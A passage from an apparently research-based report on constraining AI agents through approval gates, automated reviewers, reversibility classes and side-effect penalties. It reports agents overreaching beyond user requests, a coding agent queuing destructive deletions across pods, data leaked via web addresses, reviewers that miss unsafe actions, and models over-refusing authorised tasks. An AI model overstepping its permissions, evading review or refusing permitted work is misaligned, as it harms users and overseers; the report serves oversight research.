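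The case for relying on external limits first is strong. Li and colleagues, Parkinson and colleagues, and Tu and Tu all argue that enforcement outside the model remains necessary. Trained restraint is most useful for access the task requires. The refund agent needs its payment tool to pay customers, so the shop cannot remove it, and even an agent that always chose the least powerful tool could refund the wrong claim.

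## Which actions should need human approval, and does approval work?

The refund shop can't take away its agent's payments tool, but it can control when the agent uses it. An approval gate makes an action wait until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. The protection this gives depends on which actions the gate covers and how often the reviewer notices a bad one.

### Four kinds of gate

| Design | What makes the agent stop | In the refund shop |
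|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoint | It reaches a set point in the task | The clerk looks over the work after every 20 cases |
| Agent's own pause | Its model decides that something is missing | The agent asks which of two orders a customer means |
| Rule-based gate | Software finds that the action meets a rule | Any refund over £50 waits for the clerk |
| Automated reviewer | Another model judges the action too risky | A second model blocks a refund that doesn't fit the claim |

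Fixed checkpoints suit long tasks, where small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 30 steps without an error only about 55% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for choosing where to put the checks. The model compares the time a user spends confirming each result with the time lost when an error goes unnoticed and the user has to find the first wrong step and wait for the agent to redo everything after it. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time.

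In a test with simulated agents, 39 of 48 people preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with the checkpoints. The model is based on the assumption that users who check a wrong result always notice the error, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials.

An agent can also pause on its own. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give three good reasons to pause: a required detail is missing, the agent cannot confirm the state of the system, or the user has not approved a binding or high-impact step. They tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent should have paused, and 24 in which the user had already supplied what was needed. The table shows four of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions stopped, then the share of authorised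 actions completed.

| Model | No guidance | Instruction to pause | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |

Without added safeguards, some models let almost half of the hazardous actions through, and others held up work that the user had clearly approved. A written instruction made GPT-4o so cautious that it completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. Checks outside the model stopped the most hazards in every case. They combined a rule-based gate, which used ordinary software to look for missing details and unconfirmed states, with an automated reviewer, a separate model that judged whether the user had given permission. Each authorised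 task changes the completion rate by about four percentage points, so small differences in that rate mean little.

A rule-based gate can also keep track of facts that a single request doesn't reveal. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A request to send the auditor a file looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains the full invoices. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that records which data went into each file and checks this against the user's original limits. Used as a gate, it cut the number of malicious runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model, and from 58 to 7 for another. With the gate, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. But the gate needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked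 many actions because it could not assess them, and the completion rate for legitimate work fell to 76.7%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside its project, without review. A model checks most other actions, first with a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then with a slower check of anything the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the work. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must refer to a person.

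### When it is worth asking

In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software should decide whether to act for its user by comparing the expected utility of acting with that of not acting. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Asking the user is a third option, with its own benefits and drawbacks. Zhou and colleagues point out that this approach covers single decisions, not long chains of them, but an approval gate involves only a single decision.

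Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action that goes ahead causes a loss *L*. The reviewer catches a share *r* of wrong actions, and each check costs *c*. The expected costs are then:

- without asking: *pL*
- with asking: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Asking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

So it is worth asking when the error probability times the loss times the reviewer's catch rate exceeds the cost of asking.

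Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake that would cost £40, and a check costs £0.50. A perfect reviewer would save an average of 0.02 × £40 = £0.80 per check, so the shop should ask for approval. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of mistakes would save only about £0.11 per check, so the shop would lose money. The reviewer has to catch at least 62.5% of mistakes for the checks to pay for themselves.

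Even a poor reviewer can be worth asking about the right actions. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the £0.50 check pays for itself if the possible loss is above about £184. It also pays if the agent can pick out doubtful cases. If 20% of the cases it flags are wrong, checking one saves about £1.09. Approval is therefore most useful for actions that are likely to be wrong or costly if they are, provided the reviewer can see what is wrong with them. (Whether the shop can undo an action affects the size of the loss.)

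The rule leaves out the loss from rejecting good actions. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of them, and each rejection loses *w*, asking adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*fw* per action. This can matter more than it seems because most actions are good. If 2% of actions are bad, there are 49 good ones for every bad one.

### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. But many users have stopped reviewing at least some requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

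Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people may well underreport this. One interviewee felt that constant prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

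This loss of attention is usually called approval fatigue, and it has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do, with some reports involving both problems. Public reports are not a random sample, so these figures show how approval fails but cannot tell us how often it does.

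To measure how often people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it told them was a coding study. During each tester's session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If an action has a 2% chance of causing a £40 loss, this decline lowers the value of a check from about £0.14 to £0.04. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make the necessary ones less useful, which is a strong reason to require approval for fewer actions.

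Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode would have caught most of the commands the testers stopped.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in this result. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the catch rate on obviously dangerous commands was only 13.6%, so more motivated reviewers could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

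Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

People seem to pay more attention when a decision looks important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Users may reject a plan only because they want to adjust it, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing. But they suggest that people would rather judge a whole approach than dozens of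 separate commands.

### How much automated reviewers miss

An 11% miss rate on clearly dangerous commands is probably close to the best case. Anthropic earlier tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few actions the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

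In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy something up, for example, doesn't authorise every possible deletion. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

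An independent test found a much higher miss rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which it was easy to act on the wrong thing, such as cancelling a colleague's job along with the user's own. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode let through 115 of the unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

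Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a review. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the reviewer made little difference on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17% figure, because they designed their tasks to be ambiguous. They also tested an early version of auto mode, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the systems it protects. Anthropic reports that this change helped cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on simulated attacks by Apollo Research, an outside company. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the latest Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The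 programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed that result but wanted more independent confirmation. Neither evaluation used the ambiguous tasks, so it is unclear how much auto mode has improved on them.

### Letting users write the rules

Users could set approval rules in advance instead of answering the same question repeatedly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions that an automated reviewer had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

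| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer flags actions | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than those who approved each step (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked fewer than the group with an automated reviewer, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer prompts than the people who approved each step, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules.

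The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. "Never" would often have been the better choice. Every private-data action in the simulated day was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking anything the user had requested, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it.

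When the agent asked for approval, people who had written rules approved 66.8% of unrequested actions, while people who approved each step approved 40.3%. Yan could not determine why. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already made the important decisions, but the experiment did not test this. Participants felt similarly in control under all three systems, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well a system protects them.

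The automated reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, yet users approved 46.1% of them. A reviewer that refers flagged actions to a person can therefore stop only the ones that person rejects. Auto mode avoids this by usually blocking the action without asking the user, but then nobody corrects it when it blocks something the user wanted.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but many travellers would be happy with such a call. The simulation also had no real consequences, and people might guard their own bank records more carefully. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

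### Showing reviewers the consequences

Reviewers do better when they can see why an action matters. Hossain and colleagues gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The most detailed screen showed the combined effect of the request and the agent's earlier steps, but left the reviewer to decide whether that effect was acceptable.

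| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log, and it is uncertain whether it reduced unsafe approvals any further. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When violations depended on several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 with either screen.

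A better screen also takes longer to check: 33.2 seconds for the consequence screen, against 16.3 for the short description. If the longer check costs £0.50, as in the refund example, the shorter one costs about £0.25. With a 2% chance of a £40 loss, the consequence screen's 75.8% catch rate saves £0.61 on average and the short description's 45% saves £0.36, so each saves about £0.11 after the cost of the check. If the possible loss is £400, the consequence screen saves over £2 more than the short description, after costs. Detailed screens are therefore best kept for the most serious actions, where people are also most willing to read them.

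### Why the catch rates differ

| Test | Reviewer | What the reviewer had to stop | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's controlled study | Person | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's controlled study | Automated | The same commands | 89% |
| Anthropic's own sessions | Automated | 52 overeager actions | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues | Automated | Unauthorised changes in ambiguous tasks | 19.0% |
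| Yan | Person approving every action | Seven unrequested actions out of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Person with a short description | Six unsafe requests out of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Person shown the consequences | Six unsafe requests out of 12 | 75.8% |

People caught the smallest share in Anthropic's study, even though its commands were clearly dangerous. This is most likely because each tester saw only one dangerous command among routine prompts. People who see a suspicious request every few minutes have a reason to keep looking. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they are in most real work. Their figure of 75.8% is therefore probably too optimistic for everyday use.

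Automated reviewers aren't subject to fatigue, and auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length. They depend more on how clearly the user has said what is allowed. Auto mode was good at catching commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted, but bad at catching commands that would have been fine on a different target.

The studies also count different things as misses. Yan counted a helpful phone call that nobody had requested, while Anthropic's controlled study counted only dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues wanted to measure how well the whole system protects users, so they included actions that auto mode never reviews, which makes the reviewer itself look worse. None of these studies tested an expert checking high-stakes changes to a system they know well, so none shows that careful human review fails.

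### Counting approvals

The number of approvals is a poor measure of an agent's autonomy, because an approver who passes everything doesn't limit the agent in practice. In the refund shop's approval setup, the agent gets four cases in 100 wrong but the strict shop tolerates only one error, so the clerk has to catch at least 75% of the mistakes. A clerk who caught 13.6% would let through about three and a half. There would still be 100 approvals on record, and the agent would still be at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The setup would also look more efficient, because the clerk would have fewer mistakes to redo and would finish in about 37 minutes instead of 57.

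If the shop replaced the inattentive clerk with a reviewing model that caught 89% of the mistakes, fewer than one in 100 cases would go wrong on average. Customers would be better protected than with the clerk, even though the agent would have more autonomy because no person would be involved. A shop can measure how independently its agent works by counting the decisions that a person really examines, and how safe the arrangement is by counting the errors that get through.

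The shop can measure its clerk's catch rate by adding cases with known mistakes to the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the clerk caught 18 out of 20, the true rate could still be as low as 70%, below the 75% the shop needs. Catching 36 out of 40 would raise the lower limit to about 77%. The shop should spread the 40 cases over several batches, because a clerk who kept finding mistakes would start to look harder than usual.

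## Can autonomy be limited to actions that can be undone?

A shop that doubts its clerk's attention could instead let its agent act alone only where someone could undo a mistake, and have a person handle everything else. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effect exactly, as when the clerk reopens a closed ticket. It is compensable if someone can make up for it, but with some expense or effort or with part of the effect remaining, as when the shop sends a correction after a wrong reply. It is irreversible if no one can do either, as when the shop refunds a fraudster who has already emptied the account.

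### Penalties for closing off options

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, which depends on repeated practice. A robot that knocks an object out of its reach can't go on practising until a person puts the object back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, therefore trained simulated robots to return to their starting position as well as to do a task. The agent takes action *a* in state *s* only if

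*Q*_reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*_min

where *Q*_reset is the estimated value of trying to return after the action, and *Q*_min is a threshold that the designer sets. If the only reward is 1 for getting back, *Q*_reset is the probability of getting back. When the estimate is too low, the agent abandons the task and returns while it still can. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78%, and the agent needed no more steps to solve the task. But the agent has to learn these estimates from experience, and early in training it can still get stuck. A shop could hardly let its agent practise recovering mistaken refunds from customers.

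Some jobs also require irreversible steps. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. Instead of forbidding irreversible steps, they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − *β* × deviation

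Here *β* sets the weight of the penalty, and the deviation measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline. With a suitable *β*, the agent will accept the penalty to make the omelette, but not to shorten its walk slightly by breaking the vase.

The baseline is necessary because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one test, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry person could eat it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems.

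Krakovna and colleagues then measure deviation by "relative reachability", the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The state after the action is *s*, the baseline state is *s*′, and *S* is the set of all states. *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in state *x*, falls as *x* gets further away, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable if the agent does nothing, and an action makes three of them permanently unreachable. Ignoring distance, the penalty is 3/10. A cruder measure that only tests whether the agent can return to the baseline would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

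Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

adjusted reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could earn towards goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the total the agent could earn towards all these goals after doing nothing, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. If the agent could earn 10 towards each of two other goals after doing nothing, and an action changes those amounts to 7 and 12, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 20. With *λ* at 0.67, the action's reward falls by 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17.

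The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off switch keeps more options open, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes. Turner and colleagues' method avoided the side effects in all five of their grid-world tests, while an early form of relative reachability failed two. Five other goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, and they could be random.

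None of these methods can be easily applied to office work. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact reachability takes too much computation beyond grid worlds, and that doing nothing is sometimes a bad baseline, for example when driving a car on a winding road. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the *Q* values with scores from a group of overseers. Most recent work on such agents uses a simpler method, which is to label each action in advance.

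### The share of tools with an undo

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes because users often change their minds while an agent is working. The classes resemble those that database engineers have used since the 1980s to recover from half-finished transactions. The table applies the four classes to the refund agent.

| Class | Effect on the world | Refund agent's tools |
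|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Read ticket, read order |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Draft reply, save note, close ticket |
| Compensable | Another action leaves an acceptable result | Send reply |
| Irreversible | No remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | Issue refund (once settled), bulk-edit accounts (without a backup) |

Their "reversibility ratio" for a task *T* is the share of the available tools in the top two classes:

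*ρ*(*T*) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

The refund agent scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Removing the bulk-edit tool raises the ratio to 5/7, about 0.71. If people also send the replies and issue the refunds, it reaches 5/5. When every claim is valid, people must then take 200 actions for 100 requests. At ten seconds each, these add 33 minutes to the 57 that the clerk already spends checking and redoing cases. The total of 90 minutes is too much for the shop with a one-hour budget but fits within two hours.

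Undoing only what is necessary can save a lot of work. Zhai and colleagues changed the instructions partway through simulated tasks such as planning an event. An agent that went back only as far as the first conflicting action threw away an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, while one that started over threw away 11.41. A language model gave the two agents' results similar scores, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively.

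The ratio has serious gaps as a measure of autonomy, though. Giving the refund agent ten more look-up tools would raise its score from 5/8 to 15/18 without making anything safer. The ratio also doesn't account for approval. The agent in the approval setup has seven tools and scores 0.71, while the agent in the drafting setup has four and scores 1, even though neither can send a reply or payment without the clerk. The approval setup therefore scores lower because of tools its agent cannot use freely. If the ratio counted only what each agent can do alone, both would score 1, and it would not distinguish the two setups.

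It also leaves out how often the agent uses each tool. Anthropic did count calls, and estimated that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls on its public API were irreversible, "such as sending an email to a customer". That is still about 8,000 calls, and the sample leans towards software engineering, where saved versions make many changes easy to undo. The share would be far higher for a refund agent that reads two records, pays, replies and closes the ticket, because the payment and the reply are two of its five calls and are hard or impossible to undo.

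### Sorting 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) uses five classes, each with a policy attached, and applies them to 536 tools from 20 servers that connect agents to other software.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act alone | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
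| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act alone | 115 |

Limiting an agent to actions it can undo comes close to making it read-only. An agent limited to R0 and R1 would keep 364 of the 536 tools, but 333 of those change nothing. Of the 203 tools that do have an effect, only 31 are exactly restorable.

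Even the 31 tools in R1 may be too many. Sufi reviewed a sample of the draft labels with an AI system's help and rated 148 tools. The ratings matched the labels for 75 tools and were more pessimistic for 67. Agreement was worst in R1, the class that matters most here, where the sample included all 31 tools and Sufi's rating matched the label for only one. The check wasn't independent, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved the AI system's suggestions in batches. Some differences also came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it. Still, the two sets of labels differ enough that a company should test the undo for its own tools before relying on a published list.

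Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded benchmark runs, all from agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their rules would have made the agent ask for approval. They compared their guard with a simpler rule that requires approval before an agent writes anything.

| | Guard based on the classes | Read/write rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions paused, in 29 attack runs | 29 | 18 |
| Requests for approval, in 1,209 ordinary runs | 1,904 | 1,895 |

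The 29 runs include only attacks whose success Waghmare and Sufi could link to a particular action; they left out 18 other successful attacks. All 11 extra catches depended on counting web page visits as possible data leaks, since an agent can hide private information in the address it requests. When they counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18, the same as the simpler rule. The replay is therefore evidence for taking leaks seriously, but it hardly tests whether being able to undo actions makes an agent safer.

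The guard also asked for approval slightly more often than a rule that ignores whether actions can be undone. This weakens the main practical argument for reversibility, which is that people should have to approve fewer actions. Saving a copy before the agent added to a file, where possible, removed only one request from the ordinary runs. A pause for approval stops an attack only if the person then rejects the action, which people often fail to do.

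### What an undo can restore

Coding agents have some of the best undo systems. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that records every file it creates, changes or deletes and can reverse the latest change with one command. This log covers only changes made through the agent's own tools, but a separate system takes snapshots of the project. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving, before any destructive action, enough information to reverse it. It notes that this may not work for sent emails, published messages or requests to other companies' services, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

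Other systems restore the agent's own state. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user return an agent's whole long-term memory to an earlier version, but it does not try to reverse the agent's effects on outside services. If a user carelessly restores the refund agent's memory to a point before it paid a customer, the agent may pay that customer again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, reports that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving this information than on governing or recovering it.

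Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a good result. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work, while merging the changes kept that work. When both edits were on the same line, the merging program left the conflict for a person to settle. Even an exact undo can therefore be a mistake, especially in a shared system like the shop's, where several people may update the same customer's record in a day.

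The same action can also be reversible in one environment but not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved plain-text form, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so labeling "close tab" as simply reversible or irreversible would be wrong in at least one of these browsers.

### Is a sent email reversible?

Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4, because the recipient is an outsider who can't be made to forget it. The choice doesn't affect the reversibility ratio, which counts neither class, but it does change the policy. If replies were in R2, the refund agent could send all 100 under an approved budget, but in R4 the clerk has to authorise each one.

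Each answer is right for some emails. A second email can correct a reply that promises a refund on the wrong day, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. Because this depends on the reply's content, no single label for the "send reply" tool can be right for both cases. Waghmare and Sufi's choice is safer for an agent that handles private data, while Zhai and colleagues' choice makes sense for their purpose of adjusting to a user's new instructions.

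The shop can avoid some of this argument by changing the tool. If its email system holds each reply for an hour, the clerk can cancel a bad one before it is sent, leaving nothing to correct. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of redesign, including delaying irreversible steps, because better planning by the agent cannot remove the consequences of an action it has already taken.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose the shop also delays refunds. A wrong refund costs £40 if it goes through, and cancelling it costs £2. If the shop notices a share *d* of wrong refunds before the delay ends, the average loss from each is

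*d* × £2 + (1 − *d*) × £40

If the shop notices 90% of the wrong payments, they cost an average of £5.80 each. If it notices only 10%, the average is £36.20, so the delay has achieved very little. With an error rate of 2%, a perfect check before each payment would save about 12p per payment in the first case and 72p in the second, so a check that costs 50p is worthwhile only in the second. Customers will report some errors for free, but they are more likely to complain about getting too little than too much.

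### Scoring how well an action can be undone

Classes treat a £2 cancellation fee and a £200 one alike. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead. Before an agent changes anything, their software looks for a series of steps that would reverse the change, using rules that a person has written for each tool. An exact reversal scores *w*, the rule-writer's confidence in it. A step that only compensates scores

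*w* × (1 − loss)

where the loss reflects things like a cancellation fee. An irreversible effect scores 0. The whole series gets the score of its weakest step, and the software blocks the action if this is below 0.80. For example, a cancellation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81 and just passes.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer service in 18 combinations of six models and three industries. Average task scores rose in eight of them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks. The stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks.

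An agent whose job is to make hard-to-reverse changes, like the one at the refund shop, cannot do it under a rule that forbids them. In the retail results, the system most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may well have been entitled to.

The scoring's contribution is also unclear. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, a version with almost no rules for reversing actions, which behaved much like a ban on all changes, raised the benchmark score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Neither figure measures safety directly, because the benchmark measures whether tasks are finished correctly and doesn't record whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

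### Harm that an undo doesn't repair

Some harm happens before anyone can reverse the action. Suppose the refund agent uses its bulk-edit tool to suspend every customer's account, and the shop restores them all from a backup that evening. Customers have still spent the day unable to order or track anything. Waghmare and Sufi account for this by putting changes to access and availability in R3, even if the setting is easy to restore. That is sensible, but it mixes the seriousness of an action into a scale that is supposed to measure recovery. It would also be a mistake to treat every irreversible action as serious. An automatic "we have received your request" email can't be undone, but it almost never matters. A company therefore needs a separate estimate of how much damage an action could do, along with its class.

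Disclosure is harder to notice because it can begin with reading, which both sets of classes treat as having no effect. An agent with only reading tools has a perfect reversibility ratio, even if one of those tools fetches web pages and could therefore send data out. Waghmare and Sufi's guard addresses this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read data, the guard reclassifies as R4 any tool that could send information out, unless the destination is on an approved list. After reading an order, the refund agent would have to ask before looking up the parcel on the courier's website, unless the courier was on that list.

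Small steps can also add up. An agent might delete one of two copies of a file, which is harmless, and later delete the other. A label that calls deletion reversible because a copy exists would be wrong for the second deletion. Relative reachability would penalize that deletion, because it depends on what the agent can still reach from the current state, and its penalties accumulate over a task. POLAR also checks the current state, but its weakest-step rule gives a hundred cancellable bookings the same score as one, even though the shop would pay a hundred fees. Anthropic's 0.8% doesn't account for such combinations either, because it comes from judging each call separately.

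Closing tickets is an everyday example of this problem for the refund agent. A closed ticket can be reopened in seconds, so the tool counts as reversible. But if the agent wrongly closes 100 tickets and nobody notices for a month, many of the customers will have gone elsewhere by the time the clerk reopens them all. The shop can limit the damage by having the clerk check each group of closed tickets before the agent continues. If reopening a ticket and apologising takes three minutes, and the shop can spare an hour for repairs, the agent should close no more than 20 tickets between checks.

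## What does restricting autonomy gain, and what does it cost?

If the refund shop lets its agent close only 20 tickets between checks, the clerk needs at most an hour to repair a run of wrong closures. But the agent has to stop and wait four times before finishing each batch of 100. With most limits on an agent, the shop similarly gives up some work or time in exchange for less damage and more chances to correct the agent.

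The damage can come from an attacker or from the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic describes a long session in which its coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Its automated reviewer blocked the commands. As for correction, Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation controls exist to let a person delegate a bounded task, see what the agent did, step in while it works and contest the result afterwards. The ability to correct an agent is harder to measure, and most of the measurements concern attacks.

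### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It hides instructions in the emails, files and web pages the agent reads, to test whether the agent will also carry out one of 35 harmful actions.

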